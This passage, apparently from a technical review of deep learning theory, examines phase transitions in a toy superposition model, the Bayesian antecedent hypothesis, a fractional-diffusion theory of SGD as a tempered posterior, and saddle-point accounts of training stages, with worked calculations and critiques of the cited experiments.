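where W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, and b is a list of six biases. Every input has a single nonzero entry. To generate one, pick one of the six features at random and give it a random value μ between 0 and 1. The loss L is the average squared distance between input and output.

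Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. If feature i has the value μ, output j is ReLU(μ·(W_i·W_j) + b_j), which should be μ when j = i and zero otherwise. Two arrows at an angle of 90° or more have a dot product of zero or less, so with a zero bias the ReLU removes any interference between them. Four arrows of length 1, each at right angles to the next, therefore reconstruct four features perfectly. This arrangement, called the 4-gon, ignores the other two features. The average of μ² is 1/3 and each feature appears in one input out of six, so each ignored feature adds 1/18 to the loss, for a total of about 0.111.

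A fifth arrow causes interference, because neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72° apart and have a positive dot product. A negative bias suppresses most of the interference but also lowers the correct output, which longer arrows offset. The best compromise is arrows of length 1.170 and biases of −0.282. A feature with value 1 then produces about 1.09 at its own output and 0.14 at each neighbour's. In the 6-gon these outputs are 1.13 and 0.25, so the errors on each feature are larger, but the network no longer ignores any feature and the total loss is lower.

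### Why regular polygons are critical points

In a regular polygon, every angle between neighbouring arrows affects the loss in the same way. The angles must add up to 360°, so widening one means narrowing others, and to first order the effects cancel. The only remaining unknowns are the shared length and the shared bias, which must satisfy two polynomial equations. Chen and colleagues solved these numerically for polygons with five to eight corners.

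A pentagon is also a critical point of the model with six features. The sixth arrow has length zero and a negative bias, so its output stays at zero, and small changes to the arrow or its bias do not affect the loss.

Chen and colleagues mark further variants with superscripts. A plus means that a leftover feature has a bias of 1/12 instead of a negative bias. The network then always outputs 1/12 for this feature, which is the feature's average value, and this lowers the loss by about 0.007. A minus means that one corner of a 4-gon has such a large negative bias that its output is always zero. The 4⁺⁻-gon, for example, represents three features, outputs a constant 1/12 for one and ignores two. Chen and colleagues list 18 families of critical points for six features and do not claim that the list is complete.

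They derived λ exactly for the three families with the lowest loss:

| Polygon | λ | Loss L | Half the squared length of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.624 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.628 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.378 |

One can get these values of λ by counting the directions in which the loss curves upward, each of which contributes 1/2. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, so the count at the 6-gon is 17 of the 18 directions. At the 5-gon, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias are also free, which leaves 14. At the 5⁺-gon, where that bias is 1/12, they are not free, because the guess is optimal only if the bias has exactly this value and the sixth arrow has length zero. The count is therefore 17 again. At the 4-gons the loss is not twice differentiable, and Chen and colleagues had to estimate λ for most of them.

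### The predicted transition from the 5-gon to the 6-gon

The 6-gon fits better and has the larger λ, so the posterior should move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon as n grows. The differences are ΔL = 0.04819 − 0.06874 = −0.02055 and Δλ = 8.5 − 7 = 1.5. The constant Δc comes from the prior, a standard Gaussian whose density is proportional to exp(−½‖w‖²). Because the 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases, Δc = 6.37767 − 3.62417, or about 2.7535, which means that the prior density at the 6-gon is about 16 times lower. The free energies cross where

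−0.02055·n + 1.5·log n + 2.7535 = 0

The solution is n = 601. Without the prior term, the condition would be n/log n = 73, and the crossing would come at about n = 445.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the constant terms are poorly understood. They keep only the prior density and leave out other contributions, such as how steeply the loss rises around each polygon. Near the crossing, an error of 1 in Δc moves the critical sample size by about 55, so the prediction of 601 is only approximate.

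### Sampling the posterior

To see whether the posterior makes this transition, Chen and colleagues sampled it with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that sets trajectory lengths automatically. They drew 10 datasets at each sample size, and for each dataset they ran six chains from random starting points and kept 3,000 samples. They assigned the samples to phases by counting the corners of the smallest convex shape around the arrows and the number of positive biases. This method can mislabel a sample that resembles no known polygon, so they also clustered the samples by similarity and inspected several from each cluster.

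The leading phase changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between n = 600 and n = 700, close to the prediction. In a version with five features, the formula and the samples both showed a transition from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, and the 4⁺-gon never led in either, although it has a lower loss than the 4-gon. Murfet told Filan that the match between the theory and Bayesian transitions in toy models is "empirically and theoretically quite solid".

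The formula seems to predict the location of the transition better than its sharpness. At n = 1,000 it gives the 6-gon about 1,700 times the weight of the 5-gon, which implies about two 5-gons among 3,000 samples, but Chen and colleagues found a visible cluster. Chance differences between datasets may explain some of the discrepancy, because the formula uses the population loss and the sampler uses the loss on the dataset.

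The paper also has an unexplained factor of one half. Its likelihood is proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²), but L is the full squared distance. If the sampler used the likelihood as printed, every difference in loss would count half as much, and the predicted critical size would be about 1,300. At n = 1,000 the 5-gon would then still have about 17 times the weight of the 6-gon, but the 6-gon is clearly more common in the samples. The sampler therefore most likely used a likelihood without the half. But this reasoning assumes that the free energy formula is accurate, which is what the experiment tests. The code that Chen and colleagues link to would show which likelihood the sampler used.

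The sampling is informative only over a limited range of n. Below about 400, many samples lie far from any known polygon, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into the proportions. At n = 4,000, most chains started in the region of the 5⁺-gon and rarely left it, so the proportions mainly reflected the starting points.

### Training runs and the opposing staircases

Chen and colleagues then trained the same network with SGD on 1,000 examples. Their first experiment used the settings given earlier. They started each run at a 4-gon with a little random noise added, because this makes a run more likely to pass through high-loss plateaus. Still, only seven or eight of 30 random seeds produced a transition, depending on whether one counts the example that opens the paper. In the second experiment, they trained 400 networks for 5,000 epochs, starting from samples of the posterior at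 n = 100.

In both experiments, the loss plateaued at the losses of polygons on their list. In the opening example, the run went from the 4⁺⁺⁻-gon to the 4⁺-gon and then to the 5-gon. The loss fell in steps while the estimate of λ rose in steps, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases".

This is good evidence that SGD and the posterior share phases in this model, but it would be stronger if the runs had started from ordinary random parameters. Runs in the first experiment started next to a critical point, and runs in the second started where the posterior is concentrated at a small sample size.

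The two experiments produced eight different transitions. The table gives the loss and λ before and after each one. The last column gives the sample size at which the free energies of the two polygons cross, calculated from the paper's losses, prior terms and λ values.

| Transition | Features represented | Loss | λ | Critical n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 1 → 2 | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.6 → 1.7 | 14 |
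| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ | 1 → 2 | 0.264 → 0.215 | 1.9 → 2.1 | 23 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | 2 → 3 | 0.208 → 0.160 | 2.6 → 3.4 | 82 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 2 → 3 | 0.215 → 0.167 | 2.1 → 3.0 | 94 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | 3 → 4 | 0.153 → 0.104 | 4.1 → 5.8 | 190 |
| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 3 → 4 | 0.160 → 0.111 | 3.4 → 5.3 | 222 |
| 4⁺ → 5 | 4 → 5 | 0.104 → 0.069 | 5.8 → 7 | 237 |
| 5 → 5⁺ | 5 → 5 | 0.069 → 0.062 | 7 → 8.5 | 1,594 |

In every row but the last, the network learns to represent one more feature and has one fewer positive bias. A plausible reason is that a feature with a positive bias produces an output on every input, so its arrow receives a gradient and can grow, whereas a feature whose output is always zero receives no gradient.

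The values of λ for the 4-gons are estimates. Chen and colleagues used the same SGLD settings throughout training, and at the most degenerate polygons the estimate was negative, which is impossible for λ itself. The sampler had moved to another phase with a lower loss, so the average loss along its path was below the loss at the starting point. For the values in the table, they reduced the step size by a factor of 20 to 2,000 and discarded every chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the critical point. With this procedure, the estimates for the 5-gon, 5⁺-gon and 6-gon were 7.7, 9.9 and 9.0, against exact values of 7, 8.5 and 8.5. The standard deviations for the 4-gons were often close to 1.

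### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

From these results, Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: "The dynamical transitions α → β encountered in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents." If the hypothesis is right, whenever SGD moves from one phase to another, the second phase also overtakes the first in the posterior at some sample size.

Under the hypothesis, every SGD transition has a corresponding posterior transition, but the posterior may also make transitions that SGD never makes. One example in the toy model is the transition from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. Sampling confirmed this transition more clearly than any other, but Chen and colleagues never saw it in a training run. The distance and barriers mentioned earlier may explain its absence, but Chen and colleagues also suggest that the transition may occur with a low probability per step.

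The geometry of the 5-gon suggests a more specific reason. While the sixth arrow is short and its bias is clearly negative, neither affects the network's error on any example. The gradient with respect to both is therefore zero for every batch, so neither the slope of the loss nor the gradient noise can make the sixth arrow grow. The same reasoning would seem to rule out the move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, but Chen and colleagues observed that move. Presumably some runs reach the 5-gon's plateau before the sixth arrow and its bias have settled in the flat region.

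Chen and colleagues plotted the free energy curves of both phases for each transition that SGD did make and looked for a crossing. They concluded that six of the eight transitions probably have antecedents. The other two, from 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ to 4⁺⁻⁻ and from 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ to 4⁻⁻, are inconclusive. Their estimated rises in λ are only about 0.2 and 0.1, well within the uncertainty. Their curves cross at around 23 and 14 examples, where a large-sample formula is hardly meaningful and small changes in the constants could remove the crossing.

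The evidence for most of the other transitions is also indirect. Seven of the eight critical sizes in the table are below 400, where the sampling is unreliable. The critical size for the move from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon also depends on the λ used for the pentagon. Chen and colleagues take Δλ = 2, which roughly matches their estimates for the two polygons, and get a critical size of about 380. With the pentagon's exact λ of 7, it is about 237. Sampling therefore offers little support for the transitions that SGD makes, which do not include the one that sampling confirms best.

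When SGD moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, it went to the phase with less posterior weight. The networks trained on only 1,000 examples, and at that sample size the formula gives the 5-gon about 30 times the weight of the 5⁺-gon. The move still counts in favour of the hypothesis, because the 5⁺-gon overtakes the 5-gon in weight at a critical size of 1,594. That figure follows from exact values of λ, so the problems at low n don't affect it. But at that size each phase has only about six billionths of the weight of the 6-gon. An antecedent can therefore be a swap between two phases that hold too little of the posterior for any sampler to detect.

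### How much a rise in λ proves

Murfet writes that for sufficiently large n, the only real constraint on an antecedent is that λ must be higher in the new phase. This makes the hypothesis easy to test, because one can estimate λ before and after a transition without sampling the whole posterior.

In the toy model, though, a run that moved from plateau to plateau in order of falling loss would have produced opposing staircases almost regardless of which plateaus it visited. The 18 polygons form 153 pairs, and in 151 of these the polygon with the lower loss has the higher estimated λ. In the two exceptions (4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ with 4⁻⁻, and 5⁺ with 6), the difference is within the uncertainty. Lower loss goes with higher λ because, in this task, representing another feature both reduces the loss and constrains more of the parameters.

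The staircases are thus weak evidence that the posterior is related to the order of phases in training. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers had already found similar sequences, with falling loss and rising complexity, in deep linear networks, where saddle points can explain them without reference to a posterior.

### The slope condition

A stricter test uses runs with two or more transitions. Even if every transition has an antecedent, the antecedents could come in the wrong order. Suppose that a run goes from α to β and then to γ, and that the constants are equal. The critical sizes n₁ and n₂ of the two transitions satisfy

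n₁/log n₁ = −Δλ₁/ΔL₁ and n₂/log n₂ = −Δλ₂/ΔL₂

For n above 3, n/log n increases with n. So n₁ is smaller than n₂ only if −Δλ₁/ΔL₁ is smaller than −Δλ₂/ΔL₂. When the loss falls and λ rises both times, this is the same as

ΔL₁/Δλ₁ < ΔL₂/Δλ₂

Both ratios are negative, and the second must be closer to zero. On a plot of loss against λ, the line connecting the phases in the order SGD visits them must therefore become less steep at each transition. The earlier three-phase example, in which the posterior skipped phase B, violates this condition.

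The runs in the toy model satisfy this condition. The loss falls by 0.049 at each step from 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ through 4⁺⁻⁻ to 4⁻, while λ rises by 0.2 and then by 0.9. The loss falls by the same amount at each step from 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ through 4⁺⁻ to 4, while λ rises by 0.8 and then by 1.9. The sequence from 4⁺⁺⁻ through 4⁺ and 5 to 5⁺ has slopes of −0.0292, −0.0286 and −0.0046. The critical sizes in the table, which include the prior terms, also increase along each sequence.

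This is better evidence than rising λ alone, because the condition rules out some sequences in which the loss keeps falling. The evidence is still modest, because the first two slopes in the longest sequence are almost equal and both depend on an estimate for the 4⁺-gon with a standard deviation of 1.5. The final step, from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, is much less steep than the one before it, and that comparison is more reliable.

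### What would refute the hypothesis

The clearest counterexample would be a transition that SGD makes repeatedly, in which both the loss and λ fall and the new phase has at least as much prior weight as the old one. The new phase would then have lower free energy at every sample size, so the posterior would never switch to it from the old phase. It would be best to use exact values of λ, because an estimate can fall because of the sampler rather than a change in λ.

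Even if λ stays the same, a difference in prior density can supply an antecedent. For example, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon have the same λ, but the 6-gon has a lower loss and a lower prior density, so it overtakes the 5⁺-gon at about n = 202. A run that moved from the 5⁺-gon to the 6-gon would be consistent with the hypothesis. But if the same run had first moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, it would contradict the claim about order, because the critical sizes would fall from 1,594 to 202.

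An apparent counterexample can be challenged in two ways. First, Chen and colleagues' definition of a dynamical transition requires that the run not encounter a third critical point, so without a complete list of critical points, a move that lacks an antecedent might really be two transitions with an unnoticed plateau between them. Second, when the predicted crossing is at small n, the unknown constants can create or remove it. Calculating losses and prior terms exactly can limit both problems in the toy model. Murfet expects that proving that antecedents exist will be hard in larger systems, where researchers have to rely on estimates of λ.

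## The view that SGD reaches a tempered posterior within the region it can explore

Even if training visits the posterior's phases in the right order, we still need to know how a run behaves once it settles in one. Hennick and De Baerdemacker study this in *Almost Bayesian* (released in 2025 and published at ICLR in 2026). They compare late training to water seeping through soil. The low-loss parameters are the pores, and the network moves from pore to pore, slowed by narrow passages and dead ends. On their account, SGD eventually reaches a steady state within the region it can explore, and that state is a tempered posterior whose temperature depends on the shape of the pores.

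The theory is meant to explain why SGD and Bayesian sampling agreed closely but not perfectly in the experiments of Mingard and colleagues. Hennick and De Baerdemacker attribute the remaining differences to tempering.

### How far networks move during training

The theory starts from measurements of distance. In Brownian motion, random kicks push a particle around on a flat surface. After t steps the particle is typically about √t away from its starting point, so it takes four times as long to get twice as far. Physicists call the movement subdiffusion if the distance grows more slowly than √t and superdiffusion if it grows faster, and both are types of anomalous diffusion.

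Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, tracked how far the weights of an image classifier moved from their initial values before the first cut in the learning rate. The distance grew only as the logarithm of the number of updates, for every batch size they tried. They explain this with a random landscape in which a network must cross barriers of height proportional to d to travel a distance d. The time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, so reaching distance d takes about exp(d) updates, and the distance after t updates grows like log t.

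Chen, Qu and Gong (2020), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, measured how far the weights moved within successive windows of 1,000 steps, mostly using a 14-layer ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-10. Early in training, the network was superdiffusive over all but the shortest time lags. After about 21,000 steps, the squared displacement grew as t^0.78, and the movement was still subdiffusive in a run of 5,000 epochs. At learning rates below 0.05, no purely subdiffusive stage appeared within 500 epochs. At 0.001, the squared displacement early in training grew as t², as it does for movement in a straight line at constant speed.

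In their runs, Hennick and De Baerdemacker nearly always found a power of t rather than a logarithm. They suggest that a network can often go around a barrier through a pore instead of climbing over it. But the two laws are hard to tell apart. Both log t and t^0.15 double between 100 and 10,000 steps, and if they are scaled to match at 100 steps, they differ by about 6% at 1,000 steps.

The earlier measurements also do not point to porous geometry. Chen, Qu and Gong describe the loss surface as fractal, meaning that it has structure at every scale, but they use this to explain the fast movement early in training and attribute the slow movement later to a flatter surface. Hennick and De Baerdemacker instead attribute the slow movement to the fractal structure of the set of low-loss parameters.

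### A diffusion equation with memory

On a flat loss, the Fokker–Planck equation for Langevin dynamics makes networks spread as √t. To slow them down, Hennick and De Baerdemacker replace the time derivative in that equation with a fractional derivative, a weighted sum of all past rates of change:

𝒟ᵅp(t) = (1/Γ(1−α)) · ∫₀ᵗ p′(τ)/(t−τ)^α dτ, with 0 < α < 1

Here p is the density of networks at some point in parameter space, p′ is its ordinary rate of change and Γ(1−α) is a normalising constant. Recent changes in p count most, but the weight of older ones fades only as a power of the time since they happened. They compare this to water spreading through a sponge with unevenly spaced pores, where how quickly a spot gets wet depends on how much water other parts have already trapped.

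With m data points and training loss L_m, the equation for SGD is

𝒟ᵅp = ∇·(D∇p + γp∇L_m)

The diffusion coefficient D is the strength of the random spreading, and γ is the strength of the pull downhill. The paper gives the γ term a minus sign, which would push networks uphill, but the steady state it derives requires a plus. On a flat loss with constant D, the average squared displacement grows as t^α, so the displacement grows as t^(α/2).

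The theory does not determine α. Hennick and De Baerdemacker conjecture, by analogy with results on fractal curves, that α is proportional to the rate at which λ changes along the run.

### Spectral dimension and walk dimension

Porous geometry enters the theory through D. Physicists describe diffusion on a fractal with three exponents:

- The mass dimension d_f measures how much material there is. The amount within a distance R of a point grows as R^(d_f).
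- The spectral dimension d_s measures how quickly a random walker reaches new places. The volume it has visited by time t grows as t^(d_s/2).
- The walk dimension d_walk measures how quickly the walker gets away. Its distance from the start grows as t^(1/d_walk).

A walker that has reached distance R has visited a volume of about R^(d_f). Substituting t^(1/d_walk) for R gives t^(d_f/d_walk), which must equal t^(d_s/2), so d_walk = 2d_f/d_s. In open space with d dimensions, d_f and d_s both equal d, so d_walk is 2, as in Brownian motion. The Sierpiński triangle, made by repeatedly removing the middle quarter of every remaining triangle, has d_f ≈ 1.585 and d_s ≈ 1.365. Its walk dimension is therefore about 2.32, so a walker on it moves away from its starting point more slowly than one on an open plane.

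The volume of parameters within ε of a minimum's loss shrinks as ε^λ, which resembles the law for mass. Hennick and De Baerdemacker therefore use λ as the mass dimension, which gives

d_walk = 2λ/d_s and R(t) ~ t^(d_s/(2λ))

But ε is a difference in loss, not a distance. In a quadratic bowl with d parameters, a loss of ε corresponds to a distance of about √ε, so the mass dimension is d while λ is d/2. A free walker in d dimensions has d_s = d, so with λ as the mass dimension, the formula gives a walk dimension of 1, which means straight-line motion. Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that λ, unlike the usual mass dimension, measures how a basin's volume shrinks as the loss threshold falls, but they keep the formula. They estimate d_s from the movement of the weights, so the estimate includes any missing factor.

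The formula also requires a value of λ at every point along the run. Their "Near Stability Hypothesis" is that every point SGD visits has a metastable state nearby, whose λ can stand in for the fractal dimension at that point. They support this partly by citing how common degenerate saddle points are, but λ has no agreed definition at a saddle.

The diffusion coefficient is a squared length divided by the time needed to cover that length. Covering a length ξ takes a time of about ξ^(d_walk), so

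D = ξ² / ξ^(d_walk) = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

The length ξ is the scale over which one averages out small irregularities in the landscape. Hennick and De Baerdemacker note that ξ has no single true value. It should be large enough to smooth out local fluctuations but small enough to preserve larger structures.

### The local steady state

In a steady state p does not change, so p′ is zero at all times and the fractional derivative vanishes. If D is constant throughout the region, what remains is the steady state of ordinary Langevin dynamics at temperature D/γ:

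p_s(w) ∝ exp(−γL_m(w)/D)

The likelihood of m data points is exp(−m·L_m), so p_s is the likelihood raised to the power γ/(mD), which is the inverse temperature β. Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume γ = 1 for simplicity. Raising p_s to the power mD and multiplying by the prior then gives the posterior. If D were 1/m, SGD would sample the ordinary posterior, except that the prior would be missing.

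The memory term drops out of this result. Subdiffusion affects the steady state only through D, so the theory depends on specifying D correctly.

One of the networks in their experiments is TinyStories-1M, a language model with about a million parameters. They estimate λ = 32 and d_s = 21.4 for it, which gives a walk dimension of 2.99 and D = ξ^(−0.99). D is therefore 1.98 at ξ = 0.5 and 0.50 at ξ = 2. With γ = 1 and ξ = 0.5, the steady state is proportional to exp(−0.5·L_m), the same weighting as a posterior based on half of one data point. SGD does not spread out over high-loss parameters in this way, so the value of D cannot be taken literally.

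The relation R ~ t^(1/d_walk) leaves out a constant, K. If R = K·t^(1/d_walk), then D = K^(d_walk)·ξ^(2 − d_walk). K depends on the size of the steps, and therefore on the learning rate and the gradient noise. For TinyStories-1M, halving K would reduce D to about an eighth of its value. Without K, the theory can predict at most how D varies with the exponents, and it can't predict the temperature at which SGD samples.

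The steady state also requires the noise to be equally strong in every direction. Hennick and De Baerdemacker argue that a small enough learning rate or a large enough batch brings the noise matrix arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity. But this happens only because the whole matrix shrinks to zero, and the shape of the steady state depends on the ratio between the noise variances in different directions, which shrinking doesn't change. If two variances are 1 and 0.01, dividing both by a million makes their difference tiny, but one is still 100 times the other.

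### The effect of λ on the diffusion coefficient

Whether a larger λ raises or lowers D depends on ξ. For d_s = 20, the formula gives these values:

| | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 25 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |
| λ = 35 | 2.83 | 1 | 0.35 |

Below ξ = 1, networks spread faster where λ is larger. Above it, they spread more slowly.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker make some claims that fit ξ above 1 and others that fit ξ below 1. In the 2025 version, they define ξ as the ratio of the measurement scale to the scale of the fluctuations, and they choose a larger measurement scale, so ξ is greater than 1. Their comparison with soil fits this case, since water moves more slowly through clay, which has a higher fractal dimension than sand. But they also write that large low-loss volumes, which have small λ, trap SGD and slow it down. They support this with a derivation that assumes isotropic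 noise and no gradient, in which crossing a region takes less time when λ is larger. That fits ξ below 1, and they use ξ = 0.5 in the experiment that compares SGD with the posterior.

The reversal at ξ = 1 comes from omitting the constant K. Without K, every curve t^(1/d_walk) passes through distance 1 at time 1, so the curves cross there. With a realistic K, they would cross somewhere else. The theory therefore doesn't determine whether SGD spreads faster or more slowly in more degenerate regions at the scales that matter for training.

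### Fitted exponents in language and image models

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the theory mainly by measuring how far networks move. They trained three small language models for another 1,000 steps after the models had already been trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They also gave three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, new output layers for a smaller dataset, Tiny ImageNet. They trained these layers first with Adam and then with 2,000 steps of SGD.

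For each network, they estimated λ with SGLD and fitted a straight line to log R against log t. The slope of this line is d_s/(2λ) in the theory, so they multiplied it by 2λ to get d_s. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Model | λ | d_s | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.32 |
| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 |
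| ResNet18 | 72.05 | 0.57 | 0.004 |
| ResNet34 | 73.5 | 0.62 | 0.004 |
| VGG16 | 159.7 | 0.14 | 0.0004 |

The lines fit well, with r² (the share of the variation that a line accounts for) of 0.98 for the language models and nearly 1 for the image models. This supports a power law over the measured stretch, at least for the language models. For the image models, a slope of 0.004 means that doubling the number of steps increases the distance by only 0.3%, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over so small a range. The plot for ResNet18 includes the Adam stage, so most of the distance was probably covered before SGD began. Taken literally, the ResNet18 values would give a walk dimension of about 253, and D would be about 3 × 10⁷⁵ at ξ = 0.5 and 3 × 10⁻⁷⁶ at ξ = 2.

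Hennick and De Baerdemacker also predict that d_s is at most λ late in training, and report that this holds for a wide range of networks on MNIST. But d_s is estimated as 2λ times the slope, so λ cancels and the prediction reduces to a slope of at most 1/2. The MNIST results therefore confirm that the weights subdiffuse, but not that λ is involved. The diffusion coefficient D doesn't depend on λ either, because with d_s estimated this way, 2λ/d_s is one over the slope.

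For λ to affect D, the spectral dimension d_s would have to stay roughly the same while λ varies. The MNIST runs suggest the opposite. In 50 runs that differed only in their random initial weights, λ stayed between 18.4 and 23.8 while d_s ranged from −0.3 to 15.5. Networks with nearly the same estimated λ thus spread at very different rates. Hennick and De Baerdemacker attribute the negative values of d_s to fast early movement and negative estimates of λ near initialisation. This may account for some of the range, but it also means the fits mix two kinds of movement.

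Other MNIST results do not depend on fitting d_s. For SGD with large batches and low learning rates, the total distance a network moved correlated strongly with its average λ. This is the paper's best evidence that degeneracy and movement are connected, but it does not show that the geometry controls the movement. Both distance and λ tend to increase during training, so networks that have learned more may simply have more of both. With Adam, the correlation largely disappeared, and a TinyStories-1M run had a slope of 0.57, above the predicted limit. Hennick and De Baerdemacker attribute such differences to the way Adam rescales each parameter's steps, which changes the geometry that the optimiser responds to.

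### Slow spreading in a quadratic bowl

Weights can subdiffuse without a fractal structure. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) resumed training image classifiers whose performance had levelled off. The squared distance from where training resumed also grew as a power of the number of steps. They explain this growth with a Langevin equation for motion in a quadratic bowl that includes momentum and finite step sizes.

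Kunin and colleagues model the weights as damped springs, one for each axis of the bowl. When the damping is weak, a movement in one direction tends to be followed by a movement back, so the distance from the start grows more slowly than √t (subdiffusion). When the damping is strong, movements persist and the distance grows faster than √t (superdiffusion). Raising the learning rate weakens the damping, so a network taking larger steps can travel more slowly overall. In experiments on a ResNet-18, changing the learning rate, batch size or momentum could each move the network between subdiffusion and superdiffusion. Their formula shows how the exponent should change with the learning rate and momentum, though they could not read the exponent itself directly from it. Still, a slope below 1/2 is evidence of pores only if one can rule out an explanation of this kind.

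Kunin and colleagues also tested the steady state directly. Near a quadratic minimum, exp(−γL_m/D) is a Gaussian whose variance along each axis is inversely proportional to the curvature. They followed the ResNet-18 along two axes whose curvatures differed by a factor of about six, so under this distribution its path should have spread √6, or about 2.4, times as far along the flatter axis. Instead, it spread about equally along both. They had predicted this because the gradient noise in their model is stronger in directions of greater curvature. The result concerns two directions in one network trained with momentum, but a posterior with a single temperature has the wrong shape in those directions.

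### Comparing SGD with the posterior on the moons dataset

To test the steady state itself, Hennick and De Baerdemacker used a small artificial problem, separating two interlocking crescents of points. They trained 500 copies of a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, each starting from different random weights, on 512 points for 200 epochs. They discarded the runs that had not converged, grouped the remaining solutions into clusters, and counted the solutions in each. They then approximated the posterior with SGLD and compared the share of its samples in each cluster with the share of trained networks.

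The SGD solutions concentrated at low values of λ. Before tempering, SGD gave one cluster more weight than SGLD did. After Hennick and De Baerdemacker converted the SGD distribution with their formula at ξ = 0.5, it matched the SGLD distribution almost perfectly, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

The agreement is less impressive than this number makes it look, because they chose the value of ξ that best matched the theoretical distribution to the observed one. They did not predict the temperature independently. A fairer test would fix ξ on one set of runs and use it on another dataset or at another learning rate.

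The samples that represent the posterior are also not independent of SGD. Hennick and De Baerdemacker started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest λ, because the posterior should concentrate there. If SGLD stayed near these starting points, the comparison partly assumes what the theory predicts, and it cannot reveal a phase that carries posterior weight but that no SGD run reached. They describe the theory as one of the local posterior, which makes this choice reasonable, but the result then gives little information about how the full posterior divides its weight. Even with better starting points, SGLD with finite steps is only an approximate sampler, as Izmailov and colleagues showed by comparing it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

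The conversion can exaggerate agreement. At ξ = 0.5, any walk dimension above 2 makes D greater than 1, so with γ = 1 and 512 data points the formula raises the SGD density to a power greater than 512. A point whose density is 1% higher than another's then has more than 160 times the other's density after the conversion. If this puts nearly all the weight in one cluster, a small divergence mainly shows that both distributions concentrate on the same cluster. A problem whose posterior divides its weight more evenly would test the formula better.

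### Why the theory applies within a phase

Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret tempering as a correction for accessibility. A pocket of low-loss parameters that SGD cannot reach counts towards the volume that λ measures, but not towards the volume that determines d_s. A temperature represents this poorly because it changes how strongly differences in loss matter, but gives every point with the same loss the same density. A tempered posterior therefore still gives weight to the pocket. Excluding it requires first defining the boundary of the region SGD can reach, which the formula for D does not supply.

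The steady state also requires D to be constant, and therefore λ to be roughly constant. This may be reasonable within a phase, but two phases usually differ in λ. If D differs between them, their relative weights don't depend only on their losses and volumes. Suppose there is one parameter and two minima with zero loss, separated by a barrier of height 0.1, with γ = 1. Let D be 0.01 to the left of the barrier and 0.02 to the right. If there is no net flow, the density is e¹⁰ times as high at the left minimum as at the top of the barrier, and e⁵ times as high at the right minimum. The left minimum then has about 148 times the density of the right one, although a posterior with a flat prior would give them equal density at any single temperature. Doubling the height of the barrier would raise the ratio to about 22,000. One therefore cannot find a critical sample size by applying the local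 formula to two phases.

The evidence for subdiffusion is also in tension with the steady state. In a steady state with finite spread, the typical distance between early and late positions eventually levels off. If a run's displacement still grows as a power law, the run has not finished exploring its region, so its movement is not evidence that it has reached the predicted distribution.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that they assume an approximate steady state exists. They note that label noise could keep probability flowing indefinitely, and they leave open how long SGD takes to equilibrate and what happens if it never does. They also show that adding even a small displacement proportional to time rules out a steady state in an unbounded space. Their claims have become more cautious since the first version, in which they wrote that their results "seemingly answer the question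 of how SGD and purely Bayesian sampling are related". In the published abstract of *Almost Bayesian*, they restrict the claim to "vanilla SGD" with reasonable settings, and to a local steady state "if it exists".

Some of their runs with small batches also showed a transition called grokking, in which a network's accuracy on new data rises suddenly, long after it has fitted the training data. The weights and the estimated λ jumped at the same time as the accuracy. Hennick and De Baerdemacker conclude that the fractional derivative in time, which describes slow, trapped movement, is not enough to explain these jumps. They suggest adding a fractional derivative in space, which would allow occasional long leaps through parameter space, but they do not work out the steady state of the resulting equation.

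## The view that training stages follow from saddle points and need no posterior

Training can pause and then speed up without random noise or a steady state. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A run that passes close to a saddle slows down, drifts in a direction where the loss falls, and speeds up again as the slope steepens. According to the fourth view, this fully explains plateaus and drops. The clearest case is gradient flow, which is gradient descent on the full dataset in the limit of infinitely small steps. Its starting point determines its entire path, so it does not sample from any distribution.

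### How linear networks learn one mode at a time

The theory began with deep linear networks. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied a linear network with one hidden layer. Such a network can compute only linear functions, but its output depends on products of weights, so its training dynamics are nonlinear. They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent modes. Each mode links one input pattern to one output pattern, and its strength s is the size of the correlation between them.

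For uncorrelated inputs and suitable starting weights, the modes do not interact. Each mode then has a weight u into the hidden layer, a weight v out of it, and a loss of ½(s − uv)². Gradient flow changes the weights according to

du/dt = v(s − uv) and dv/dt = u(s − uv)

If u and v are both zero, neither changes. The origin is a saddle, because the loss falls if the weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. When u = v, the product a = uv follows

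da/dt = 2a(s − a)

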